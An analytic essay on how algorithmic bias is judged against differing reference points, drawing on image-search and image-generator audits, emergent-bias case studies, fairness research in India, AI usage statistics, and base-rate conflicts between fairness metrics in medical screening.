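Auditors usually do not know what the developer took to be normal, so they supply their own reference point. For example, Kay, Matuszek and Munson used US labour statistics in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). They downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations, had three paid workers label the people in each picture as men or women, and kept the 45 occupations with clear enough results. For an occupation in which half the workers are women,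 their model predicts that about 45% of the people pictured will be women (95% confidence interval 39% to 48%). They also found weaker evidence that the search exaggerated stereotypes. In jobs dominated by men, underrepresentation and exaggeration both lowered the share of women in the pictures, leaving it below the share in the statistics. In jobs dominated by women, exaggeration raised that share and roughly cancelled the underrepresentation.

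Kay and colleagues call the labour statistics a gold standard for how many women do each job, but they take no position on what the pictures should show. They say designers could make a search engine exaggerate stereotypes, match reality or show equal numbers, and each option gives a different reference point. In an invented job where 20% of workers are women, a results page showing 15% women is 5 points below reality and 35 points below balance. If the designer's target is a stereotype of 10%, the same page shows 5 points too many women.

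Users may not share the auditor's reference point. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues altered the proportions of men and women on results pages, and participants gave higher ratings to pages that matched the stereotype of the job. An operator who tuned the search to please users would therefore risk moving the results further from the labour statistics.

An observer's reference point can also move. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later showed them altered image search results and immediately asked again. The images had a small but significant effect on the estimates. An effect of that size implies that replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points. The experiment measured only immediate effects, and only on beliefs about how many women do a job, not about what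 is fair. Still, if a search engine gradually shifts what its users think is normal toward what it shows them, they will perceive less bias even though the results have not changed.

The choice of S matters as much as the choice of O. Kay and colleagues noticed that many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not work in construction. An auditor who recorded only the share of women would miss this problem, which could occur even on a page that matched the labour statistics perfectly. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of image generators, adds such dimensions to S by measuring differences in how the generators depict women and men in an occupation, including their age gap.

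Some auditors choose not to set a normative standard. Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017), in *Competent Men and Warm Women*, searched Bing for "person" and for 68 character traits, such as "intelligent person", in its British, American, Indian and South African markets. In the full results for "person", 42% of the photographs showed men or boys and 18% showed women or girls. The software that labelled the pictures missed slightly more women than men, but people who checked the British results also found about twice as many photographs of men as of women. The researchers saw no clear baseline for such a general search, since no official statistic records what a person looks like, so they compared the markets with one another.

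The published study sorted the traits into clusters by the gender of the people pictured, although Giunchiglia and colleagues, who include Otterbacher, describe the method as averaging the differences between pairs of markets. Forty-one traits fell into the same cluster in all four markets. For example, "intelligent" and "rational" were always masculine, and "emotional" and "sensitive" were always feminine. The other 27 varied by market. "Creative", "dominant" and "energetic" were masculine in Britain and South Africa but feminine in the United States and India.

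Comparing markets can show that a search engine behaves differently in different places, but not which market is biased. It also misses any bias that all the markets share. If the results for "intelligent person" show mostly men in every market, the distance between markets is close to zero. The agreement on 41 traits is weaker evidence of a common stereotype than it seems, because the search engine often returned the same pictures in different markets. Nearly 80% of the results were identical in Britain and South Africa, and a little under half in the United States and India.

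Even Otterbacher and colleagues needed a baseline for one of their questions, whether pictures that defy a stereotype show people in a worse light. They used the British photographs for "person". Software attached words suggesting power to 64% of the men in those photographs and to 79% of the men in photographs of a "determined person". For women, the figures were 35% and 30%, so determination was associated with more power only in pictures of men.

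In the other audits that Giunchiglia and colleagues review, the reference point often comes from the same system or from its competitors. One team tested a program that flags toxic comments on Wikipedia by comparing its error rates on comments with and without words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another team compared a search engine's results with a pool of results from several other engines. Giunchiglia and colleagues interpret all these choices as attempts to find a "cultural consensus". A consensus is easier to defend than one researcher's opinion, but comparing an engine with its competitors won't reveal a slant they all share.

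A more recent audit illustrates how changing the reference point can reverse the result. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial image generators on 75 occupations, using a tool made by Aymara, the company where he works. He compared each generator's departure from an equal split between men and women with the departure in labour data. Google's Imagen 4 Fast exaggerated the imbalance by 0.60% relative to US data but reduced it by 2.00% relative to global data. These differences are too small to be reliable evidence about Imagen, because each generator produced only 25 pictures for each type of job, so one picture can change the share of men by 4 percentage points. Contreras also obtained the labour figures by asking language models to look them up.

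### Errors that cancel

The formula for average perceived bias ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose an observer expects 50% women, and one search shows 40% on half of its pages and 60% on the other half. Each page is 10 points off, so the average perceived bias is 10, even though the errors cancel out. A search that shows 40% on every page also averages 10. Most people, like statisticians, would call the second search biased and the first merely inconsistent.

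The best reply is to record the direction of each error as well as its distance. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) gives each set of pictures a score that is positive if the set leans towards men and negative if it leans towards women. Of 300 sets from three image generators, 74.7% leaned towards men and 31.7% contained only men, so the errors do not cancel out. In the notation of Giunchiglia and colleagues, an auditor can average the outputs first and then measure how far that average is from O. For the two searches above, this gives 0 and 10.

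Relying on direction alone would be a worse mistake, though. In the audit by Contreras, the generator Gen-4 showed men in 46.7% of its pictures, which looks close to an equal split. But it showed men in 96% of pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 4% of stereotypically female ones. Across the three types of job he tested, its average distance from 50% is 34 points. Imagen's 0.60% is likewise, by Contreras's formula, the average of an exaggeration of about 22% in male jobs and a reduction of about 21% in female jobs. Someone who asks only for pictures of engineers never sees the pictures of nurses that balance the total, so the average distance describes that person's experience better.

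The average also depends on what counts as one output. Suppose an observer considers 40% women normal, and an auditor treats each picture as a separate output, scoring a woman as 100 and a man as 0. Each picture of a woman is then 60 away from the reference point, and each picture of a man is 40 away. A page with exactly 40% women has an average distance of 48, while a page showing only men has an average distance of 40 and so appears less biased. The problem disappears if the auditor treats the whole page as one output, which is in effect what Kay and colleagues did when they compared proportions.

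### Developers who miss their own standard

A developer acting in good faith can still perceive bias in her own system, although Giunchiglia and colleagues write that this bias will be zero, "assuming that she acts in good faith". She may want her image search to show 50% women and find that it shows 35%, because of a programming error or what the system learned from its data. The bias she perceives is then 15 percentage points. *Transparency Paths* itself contains a counterexample. A vegan developer from southern Europe trains a program about eating habits on data from Mongolia, where people eat a lot of meat, and she will probably think the program is biased.

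*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested whether language models follow the rules their developers publish. It used prompts written to test each rule, and a model from the same company judged whether the answers complied. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Some of the failures were due to the wording of the rules. One OpenAI rule on emergencies called for disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked down answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Such answers miss the standard as written but perhaps not the one the developer had in mind.

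OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar gap. The company scored its models from 0 to 1 on about 500 politically varied prompts, with 0 meaning no bias by its own criteria. No model scored 0, and neither did the reference answers OpenAI created to illustrate its standard. A developer's standard may also be inconsistent. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on situations where two of a developer's principles conflict, and found direct contradictions in the published rules. If two rules require different answers, O_D is not a single point, and no output can be at distance zero from both answers.

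In defence of Giunchiglia and colleagues, one can read good faith as a simplifying assumption that the system does what its developer intended. This separates two sources of perceived bias. Under straight-line or summed distance, and provided that everyone uses the same space,

||a − O_V|| ≤ ||a − O_D|| + ||O_D − O_V||

The bias an observer perceives is at most the developer's failure to meet her own standard plus the disagreement between her standard and the observer's. Assuming good faith sets the failure to zero, so any remaining bias comes from the disagreement. This supports the paper's central claim that a system can seem biased even when it works exactly as planned.

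In the image search, a developer who wants 50% and gets 35% has missed her own standard by 15 points. Emeka shares that standard, so all the bias he perceives comes from her failure to meet it. Carla expects 40%, which is 10 points below the developer's standard, but she perceives a bias of only 5 points because the output is 35%. An observer who sees only the results page cannot tell how much of the bias they perceive comes from the developer's failure and how much comes from disagreement with her standard.

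### Distance and harm

A large distance may be harmless, as with the snail labelled as food, while a small skew in a program that identifies criminal suspects could lead to an innocent person being jailed. The model also doesn't account for whether an observer's reference point deserves respect. Deniz perceives the most bias in the image search, and he would perceive just as much if his expectation of 15% came from contempt for women. On Kelly's account, by contrast, only a departure from a genuine norm would count as bias.

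*Transparency Paths* offers a partial reply. After measuring the distance, the observer checks whether the output falls inside a region they have marked in advance as biased, using a value judgement to set its boundaries. If the image search operator tolerates gaps of up to 10 points, Carla's 5 points do not count as bias, but Deniz's 20 and Emeka's 15 do. The food example shows why this judgement has to be separate from the measurement. If both developers measure in the same way, the Mongolian finds data about vegans as far from normal as the vegan finds data about Mongolians. But she may object to eating meat on moral grounds, while he objects on the practical grounds that vegetables are hard to grow in a cold climate.

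An auditor could also build harm into the metric by weighting properties by how much they matter, so that a gap in wrongful arrests counts for more than a gap in the ages of people in pictures. Either way, the geometry does not supply the moral judgement. The region also need not be symmetrical. An operator might count a shortage of women as bias but not a surplus, on the grounds that women have faced discrimination in the occupation. Deniz's complaint would then not count, although his distance is the largest, and the operator should give him a moral argument for excluding it.

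## Case reports of systems used by people their designers did not imagine

Friedman and Nissenbaum developed their three kinds of bias by studying 17 real computer systems in fields such as banking, medicine and law. One of these, emergent bias, can come from the mismatch between imagined and actual users described in steps 1 and 2 of the argument. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020) explain in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* that it can also arise when society gains new knowledge or changes its values after the designers have finished.

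### Airlines, couples and citizenship

In the 1980s, American travel agents looked up flights in reservation systems that belonged to large airlines. The software ranked journeys higher if a single airline flew every leg. Friedman and Nissenbaum ask what would happen if a group of domestic airlines set up such a system and later opened it to international ones. Among the domestic airlines, the rule causes no systematic unfairness. Once international airlines join, the same rule disadvantages a whole class of airlines. For example, if a passenger flies from Phoenix to New York with American Airlines and then on to London, British Airways ranks lower for the second leg because it did not fly the first, although the passenger has to change planes in New York either way.

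This innocent history is a thought experiment. In the real dispute, rival airlines complained to the US Justice Department about the systems' owners, American and United, whose own flights benefited from the ranking. The case also shows that a design can overlook people who don't use it. Travel agents used the systems, but the ranking hurt rival airlines and perhaps passengers who never saw the screen.

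The second case is the program that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Graduates rank hospitals, hospitals rank graduates, and the program matches them. When its designers worked out the procedure in the early 1950s, few women attended medical school, so they had little reason to think about couples. Later, more couples entered the match and wanted jobs near each other. Suppose Hana and Ivo would both like to work in Boston, would accept Denver, and above all want to avoid being apart. If each submits a separate list with Boston first and Denver second, the program may send Hana to Boston and Ivo to Denver. Each gets one of their top two choices, but they end up apart because they cannot rank pairs of jobs on separate lists.

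Critics also said that the match was biased against rural hospitals, which have trouble filling their posts because most graduates prefer cities. Friedman and Nissenbaum say that reasonable people may differ on this. Someone who thinks graduates should be free to choose where they live will say that the program did its job, while someone who thinks rural patients have a claim to a fair share of new doctors may call the same result unfair. Unlike the couples, the rural hospitals were a group the designers had foreseen. The dispute is about which standard of fairness to apply, so this case supports step 5 better than the others do. It supports only the modest reading, though, because a disagreement between reasonable people may still have a right answer.

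In the third case, researchers at Imperial College London turned the British Nationality Act of 1981 into a program that works out whether someone is a British citizen. The researchers worked among people who knew immigration law well, but Friedman and Nissenbaum expected the eventual users to be immigration advisers, or even laypeople abroad with little access to British lawyers. Some of the program's questions are hard to answer without legal training, and it doesn't mention other laws that might help an applicant. An expert who got a negative answer would know to look for those laws, but a layperson would probably take the answer as final and send the client away. The program could therefore apply the Act perfectly and still put those clients at a disadvantage. This is a forecast, not a report of clients who were turned away.

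The foreign airlines had different routes, the couples had a preference that the form could not record, and the laypeople knew less law, so none of these three mismatches depends on a clash of values. Friedman and Nissenbaum do describe a hypothetical clash of values, in which a mathematics game rewards competition but the pupils come from a culture that prizes cooperation. Because this example is hypothetical, their cases are better evidence for steps 1 and 2 than for step 3, the claim that ideas of what is normal or fair vary.

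The cases also cannot show how common emergent bias is, because 17 systems from various fields are not a random sample of software. A shortage of later cases does not show that it is rare, either. Simon and colleagues report a concern that research on fairness in machine learning focuses on preexisting bias, which comes from society, and neglects technical and emergent bias.

### How designers come to imagine the wrong user

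In *User Representations*, Akrich (1995) wrote that innovators picture their future users in many ways and build those pictures into their technical choices. Sociologists call the result a script, because it gives users a part to play. For instance, a ticket machine that accepts only bank cards has a script in which every passenger has a bank account.

Designers can check their assumptions about users with surveys and tests, but Rommes (2000) notes that they often unconsciously see themselves as representative of users. Researchers call this the "I-methodology". Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, found it in the design of one of Europe's first online community networks.

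The Digital City opened in Amsterdam in January 1994, with money from the city council, which hoped to interest more people in local politics before the March elections. Users collected email at a virtual post office and read about local politics in a virtual town hall. The founders promised that even people who knew nothing about computers could take part, and they installed public terminals around the city, including one in an old people's home. A survey that April found that users were mostly young and highly educated, and only 9% were women. A third had little or no experience of computer networks, so the project attracted newcomers, but its users were not representative of the city's population.

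Rommes and colleagues interviewed the founders to find out how this had happened. The founders had started with simple menu-based software from American community networks. But they wanted to offer everything the internet could do, so the main programmer, Félipe Rodriguez, added about six other packages, and the same key then did different things in different parts of the city. Users had to learn by trial and error. Rodriguez defended this because he had discovered the internet that way himself and found it fun. When the subject of what users wanted came up, he laughed and said they had not built the system to meet demand. The manual's writer wrote down how he had taught himself. He assured readers that the basics were fairly easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before, so the manual assumed computer experience even though the system was meant for everybody.

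The project's leader, Marleen Stikker, was a woman who had felt out of place on earlier networks among "boys, mostly science students". The group that developed the idea of the city included four women and about fifteen men. The team still paid no extra attention to female users. Stikker did not set out to recruit women, and men did most of the programming. Having some women on a team evidently does not guarantee that anyone will ask what other women need.

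Whether the design kept women away is less clear. Most computer owners were men, as Rommes and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody built a second version of the city for comparison. Their view that the interface suited men rests partly on other research, which found trial-and-error learning more common among boys. The interviews are better evidence of how the founders' idea of the user changed during the work, although they were recalling events from four years earlier.

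AcaWiki's *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a summary of a 2004 paper by Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, describes a similar outcome for New Topia, a commercial Dutch virtual city that people visited through a television and a telephone line. Its corporate sponsor also wanted to reach everyone and had a financial reason to succeed, but it did little testing before the launch. Later tests showed that the main users were young single men without computers. Most other people simply didn't use the service, rather than adapting it to their own needs or campaigning for a better one.

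This makes such mismatches hard to count. A company that studies only its current users will hear little from people who gave up in the first week, and its satisfaction figures may improve when they leave. Researchers can make the opposite mistake and generalise from a few well-told failures. *Searching for Structure*, an article on gender in human-computer interaction, states that technical products are still predominantly developed by men for men. It cites four works for the resulting lack of accessibility. One is the 2004 paper, whose two Dutch virtual cities from the 1990s are weak evidence of how often this happens today.

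### Assumptions that failed in India

Many assumptions can fail at once when a system, or a method of checking it, moves to another country. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts, 24 of them based in India. All 36 had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. The interviewers, who worked for Google, asked about discrimination, data, law and the people who build AI. They also examined news reports, policy documents and earlier research on algorithms in use in India.

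Most fairness research looks at race and gender, the divisions that dominate public debate in the United States. The Indian study adds caste, religion, class, disability, ethnicity, gender identity and sexual orientation. Caste is an inherited social rank, and Dalits, who rank lowest, make up about 17% of India's population. Deleting caste from records does not hide it, because a surname, an occupation or spending on beef can reveal someone's caste or religion.

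Some familiar clues to people's background work differently in India. In the West, a postcode is often a good clue because past segregation left neighbourhoods fairly uniform, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. The meaning of a clue can also vary within the country. One computer scientist said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, while in a village its owner is "the richest in town". An auditor who uses a checklist from abroad may therefore test for the wrong groups or rely on the wrong clues to identify them.

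Fairness tests usually assume that each record describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones from relatives, many people use several SIM cards, and some change their numbers frequently. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of a household sometimes answers for the women, and the interviewer records his answers as theirs. A data set could then contain equal numbers of men and women but consist largely of men's opinions. Other people are missing altogether, since about half the population had no internet access at the time of the study. Most of those without access were women, rural people and members of indigenous groups.

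Popular lending apps treated people as good credit risks if they phoned their parents daily, had more than 58 contacts and played car-racing games, according to research that Sambasivan and colleagues cite. Many interviewees thought the developers had pictured a middle-class man, even though studies of small loans show that women have high repayment rates. One interviewee had found women borrowing in male relatives' names to get around what they saw as a bias in the scoring. If the women repay, the men get the credit history, and a model that learns from those records will underestimate how reliably women repay.

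The interviewees also said that people had little chance of redress when something went wrong. One described a blind passenger who booked a taxi through an app and wanted to pay electronically. The driver insisted on cash, then drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it. In public services, officials and local workers used to help people sort out problems, but automated systems had removed many of these staff. One researcher explained that when a central server stops a family's welfare payments, the family does not know what has gone wrong or whom to ask.

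Sambasivan and colleagues compare this with facial recognition in the United States, where evidence of bias led to bans and moratoria. Researchers there could get data and test the software, journalists reported what they found, and companies and lawmakers responded. The interviewees said India lacked much of this. One of them, a journalist, said the technology press mostly covered business and did not ask companies or the state tough questions. Equally sound audits can have large effects in one country and almost none in another.

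India also has its own standards of fairness. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations, the quotas that the constitution allows for Dalits, indigenous groups and others to make up for centuries of subordination. These quotas can set aside between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, so a program that fills a fixed share of university places from disadvantaged groups could be carrying out the law in India but breaking it in the United States. This is the study's clearest support for step 3.

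Indians do not all agree with one another either, although Giunchiglia and colleagues suggest that people who share a culture can typically agree on whether a system is biased. Several interviewees described Indian AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. One said these engineers had never faced discrimination in their lives and asked, "fairness for who?" Replacing a foreign developer with a local one would not necessarily make the imagined user more like a Dalit sanitation worker.

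The interviews are limited because the researchers chose experts for their experience with injustice, and these experts spoke on behalf of communities that most software overlooks. Many feared, for example, that apps for reporting unsafe streets marked Dalit and Muslim areas as dangerous because middle-class users supplied the reports. This is plausible, but showing that it happens, and how often, would require comparing the apps' maps with independent crime data.

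### Why borrowers put up with harmful terms

Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, interviewed 29 people on low and middle incomes, mostly from the states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used apps that offer small loans within minutes. The lenders use machine learning to estimate risk from information such as location, type of phone and text messages about payments. All the borrowers had lost a significant part of their income during the COVID-19 pandemic.

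Lenders often kept 20 to 25% of a loan in fees, so someone who borrowed 10,000 rupees (about $135) might receive 7,500. They then charged interest of 15 to 35%. Some demanded access to the borrower's contacts and photographs. When one man fell behind, debt collectors sent his picture and loan details to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and at one point attempted suicide.

Very few of the borrowers criticised the apps, even though they knew of such risks, partly because their alternatives were bad. Banks asked for documents and guarantors that many borrowers did not have. A local moneylender had charged one borrower 500 rupees in interest on a one-month loan of 2,000 rupees and harassed the borrower for the money. Relatives sometimes humiliated people who asked for help. One mother who needed school fees was told to move her child to a free government school. An app paid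 out immediately, without anyone else having to know.

The borrowers were also grateful, and several compared the app to a friend in need. They felt accepting help obliged them to accept the conditions, and that failing to repay would be cheating. One expected Allah to punish it. Some saw their personal data as a pledge, like gold left with a pawnbroker, and thought only people who meant to cheat would refuse to hand it over. When something went wrong, they tended to blame themselves. One woman was confident of her credit record, but when an app rejected her without explanation, she assumed she had made a typing mistake.

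These answers show a problem with measuring bias by what users perceive. One borrower, who identified as dark-skinned, praised the app because it did not see caste, religion or skin colour, but also talked about using a photo-editing program to look paler in case the technology treated dark faces worse. If a survey had asked whether the app was fair, this borrower would probably have said yes. Whether such acceptance makes the terms fair is a moral question, but it clearly makes complaints a poor way to detect harm.

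Ramesh and colleagues did not test the apps, so their study cannot establish whether the software treated women or dark-skinned people worse. Some participants were delighted to take part because they hoped the report would convey their thanks to the loan companies, so the group may have been more favourable to the lenders than borrowers in general are. The lead interviewer's name and dialect revealed a privileged caste and class, which may also have affected what people were willing to say.

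The lenders reached the users they had imagined, people whom banks turned away. The policies meant to hold lenders accountable often rest on a mistaken picture of these users as people who distrust algorithms, read what companies disclose and complain if they dislike it. Several of the borrowers had clicked "I agree" without trying to understand the terms, and few could remember them. Ramesh and colleagues therefore recommend spaces where users can share bad experiences anonymously and make demands together, since someone who is ashamed of a debt is unlikely to challenge a lender alone.

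### A definition of fairness that depends on context

One option is to include the setting in the definition of fairness. UnBias, a British research project, tried this in a questionnaire before its February 2017 workshop in London for people from universities, schools, charities and companies. The organisers proposed that judging fairness means comparing how an algorithm works, what it produces, or both, with the values of a society and culture, and that the judgement depends on the context. Participants could rate this definition from 0 (useless) to 5 (excellent).

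*Summary report of outcomes 1st UnBias Stakeholder workshop* (Koene, Webb and Patel, 2017) records that most participants rated the wording "good" or a "reasonable starting point". It does not give the number who chose each answer, and it gives attendance as 15 in the text but lists 26 names in an appendix. The ratings show that a small group of interested professionals found the wording acceptable, but not that the public would, or that the group could have used it to settle an actual dispute.

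The definition came with examples of what an evaluator might compare, including the total of all outcomes, the worst case, and the gap between the best and worst outcomes. These measures can favor different versions of the same program. If one version gives two groups benefits of 10 and 4, and another gives them 6 and 5, the first has the higher total, but the second has the smaller gap and the better worst case. People could accept the definition and still disagree about which version is fairer.

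One participant asked whose values the evaluator should use as the reference, and doubted that European values would match those of other regions. Another wanted to measure algorithms against individuals' values, because these can differ fundamentally from their society's, and gave Turkey and Saudi Arabia as possible examples. A context-dependent definition has to specify whose values count within a context, and this one does not. The participant who rated the definition "way off" objected that algorithms are only tools, so people should judge the aims and methods of those who use them.

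Another suggestion was to let each user adjust the algorithm, on the grounds that fairness is subjective. This could work for a news feed, where one reader's settings need not change what anyone else sees. Koene and colleagues point out that some systems cannot consider each user separately, and that a definition of fairness everyone approves is even harder to find for those systems. In the medical residency match, for example, Hana and Ivo cannot choose their own version of fairness, because any job they gain is one that another graduate does not get.

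## Measurements of the same system in different populations

Interviews and case histories can show that designers pictured the wrong users, but they seldom show how much worse the system worked as a result. Measuring this requires running the same system on two populations and comparing its output with known correct answers. Medical researchers are well placed to do this because hospitals record patients' eventual diagnoses. Usage figures from AI companies give a rough idea of how much the users of the best-known systems differ from the people who build them.

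### Where developers build AI and where people use it

The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual report on AI. Users are much more spread out. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Language is only a rough guide to where people live, since a Spanish speaker may live in Texas and an English speaker in Mumbai. But according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*, India alone had 100 million of about 800 million weekly users in early 2026, second only to the United States.

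India ranks high in total use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude but low in use per head. In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use with what the size of its working-age population would predict. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as predicted and Canada 2.9 times, while Indonesia, India and Nigeria used it 0.36, 0.27 and 0.2 times as much. On average, a working-age person in Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that India was among the five countries with the most total use, and that income per head explained much of the unevenness between countries. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by July Australia ranked first per head, with more than six times its predicted use.

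Microsoft publishes a broader estimate, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI products. For the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to *Microsoft Report* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives first-quarter figures of 27.5% for the North and 15.4% for the South, so the gap grew by half a percentage point. National rates varied far more. The rate was 64.3% in Singapore, 33% in the United States, 40.6% in South Korea, according to Nam's *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (2026), and 13.4% in Thailand, according to a 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Microsoft calculates these rates by adjusting data that software sends back to the company, so they are probably least reliable where few people use its products.

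The Global South has a lower rate of use but many more people. If Microsoft's three percentages are averages over individuals, they imply that the South has about 79% of the world's working-age population and 68% of the users. A developer who pictures the typical user as someone in a rich country therefore has a minority of users in mind. The South here probably includes China, which has its own AI developers.

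The sex ratio also differs between users and developers. OpenAI guesses the sex of its users from their first names, and by this measure women now account for most ChatGPT use. Women send more messages than men in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while men send most of them in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. No country comes close to having equal numbers of men and women among its AI researchers and developers. Stanford HAI cites Saudi Arabia (32.3% women) and Australia (30.1%) as countries where women's share is relatively high.

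Part of the difference in usage may come from the systems themselves. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for a model to learn from. This held after Microsoft adjusted for income and internet access. Microsoft also attributes some of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. Both findings fit the idea that people avoid systems that work badly in their language, although schooling or the price of a subscription could also limit use.

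People may use the same product for different things. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compared more than 70 countries by how much computation ChatGPT used on reasoning for each user. Harder questions usually take more computation, and the leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. A test based on questions from the leading countries could miss faults that matter in the lagging ones.

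These figures support step 2 of the argument, that actual users differ from the ones developers imagined, at least if developers tend to imagine people like themselves. They do not show that anyone gets worse results.

### The same error rates with different consequences

A system can become unfair by a common measure of fairness when it is used in a new country, even if it works just as well there. Suppose a screening test catches 80% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In country A, 200 of every 1,000 people are ill in both the towns and the villages. In country B, the illness is just as common in the towns, but only 50 of every 1,000 villagers have it.

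| Per 1,000 people | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Share of flagged people who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, townspeople | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Country A, villagers | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Country B, townspeople | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| Country B, villagers | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In country B an ill villager is as likely as an ill townsperson to get a correct result, and the same is true of healthy people. The test therefore meets the standard of equal error rates in both countries. Another common standard, predictive parity, requires that flagged people be equally likely to be ill in each group. Because the patients differ, the same test meets this standard in country A but not in country B, where a flagged townsperson is probably ill and a flagged villager is probably healthy.

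The developer could try to repair this by making the test more accurate for villagers. Suppose it still catches 40 of the 50 ill villagers but flags 20 healthy ones instead of 95. Two-thirds of flagged villagers are then ill, the same share as among flagged townspeople. But the test wrongly flags 2.1% of healthy villagers and 10% of healthy townspeople, so the error rates are no longer equal.

The reason is easiest to see with odds, which compare the number of ill people in a group with the number of healthy ones. The test is eight times as likely to flag an ill person as a healthy one (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of illness by eight:

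odds of illness after a flag = odds before the test × (share of ill people flagged ÷ share of healthy people flagged)

Before the test, the odds that a townsperson is ill are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies them by 8, to 8 to 4. For villagers in country B, the odds start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and a flag raises them to 8 to 19. Two groups that start with different odds must end with different odds if the test multiplies both by the same number. Among tests that catch anyone who is ill, the only exception is one that never flags a healthy person.

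Chouldechova (2017) described this conflict for predictions of reoffending, the subject of the COMPAS dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) proved a related result for scores. Ideally, a given disease-risk score would correspond to the same risk in every group, ill people would have the same average score in every group, and so would healthy people. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or its predictions are perfect.

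How much the failure in country B matters depends on what the doctor does after a villager is flagged. If the doctor orders a cheap second test for everyone flagged, the healthy villagers lose an afternoon. If the doctor operates on everyone flagged, 95 healthy villagers have surgery for every 40 ill ones. A doctor who knew the base rates could avoid this by asking for more evidence before operating on a villager. Disclosing those rates would help, but the developer in country A may not know how common the illness is in country B's villages, so someone in country B would have to supply that number.

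Base rates can differ widely even within one collection of records. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a program that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, built and tested on more than 220,000 images. The share of patients with the condition ranged from 10% to 24% across recorded groups. When software grouped the X-rays by visual similarity instead, the range widened to between 8% and 61%. If the imaginary screening test were used on these patients, its flags would be right 47% of the time in a group with a base rate of 10% and 72% of the time in a group with a base rate of 24%.

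Base rates also affect the simplest measure of performance, accuracy, which is the share of all patients for whom a program is right. The imaginary test is right about 80% of ill people and 90% of healthy ones, so it is more accurate where more people are healthy. Its accuracy would be 89% in the group where 8% are ill and 84% in the group where 61% are. An auditor who compared only accuracy might conclude from the five-point gap that the test is worse at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones in the second group, when the groups differ only in the share of people who are ill.

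### What happens when a medical system moves

In practice, moving a system to a new population usually changes more than the base rate. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that recognises skin conditions from photographs. It was trained on 12,024 cases from clinics in two American states, then tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the program's top three guesses. On American patients, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points, so an auditor there could reasonably have called the program fair. On Colombian patients, the gap was 12.86 points.

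To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues looked for three kinds of change. First, the patients might differ in age or sex. Second, patients of the same age and sex might have different illnesses, or doctors might label the same illnesses differently. Third, the photographs might differ even between patients who matched in all these ways. The researchers gave some records more weight than others so that the two sets of patients matched on one characteristic, then tested whether the remaining differences were too large to be due to chance.

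The Colombian patients were older than the American patients, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed significantly in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the American cases, and actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sunlight, was more common in the Colombian ones. The number of photographs also differed. For one group of harmless growths in these older women, the typical American case had three pictures and the typical Colombian case had five, although the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

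None of these differences involves a disagreement about values, so the study supports steps 1 and 2 but not step 3. However, the study covers only one program and one move, and the researchers tested the program on stored cases, so no patient received a wrong diagnosis because of it.

Schrouff and colleagues also explain when a system that is fair in one place stays fair in another. Error rates stay equal if the system's data on people with the same group and condition are distributed the same way in both places. This is true of the imaginary screening test, so its error rates stay equal in country B. A different standard, demographic parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group. It still holds if the data on each group as a whole are distributed the same way in both places. The data on villagers are distributed differently in country B because fewer villagers are ill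 there. The test flags 24% of both groups in country A, but 24% of townspeople and 13.5% of villagers in country B.

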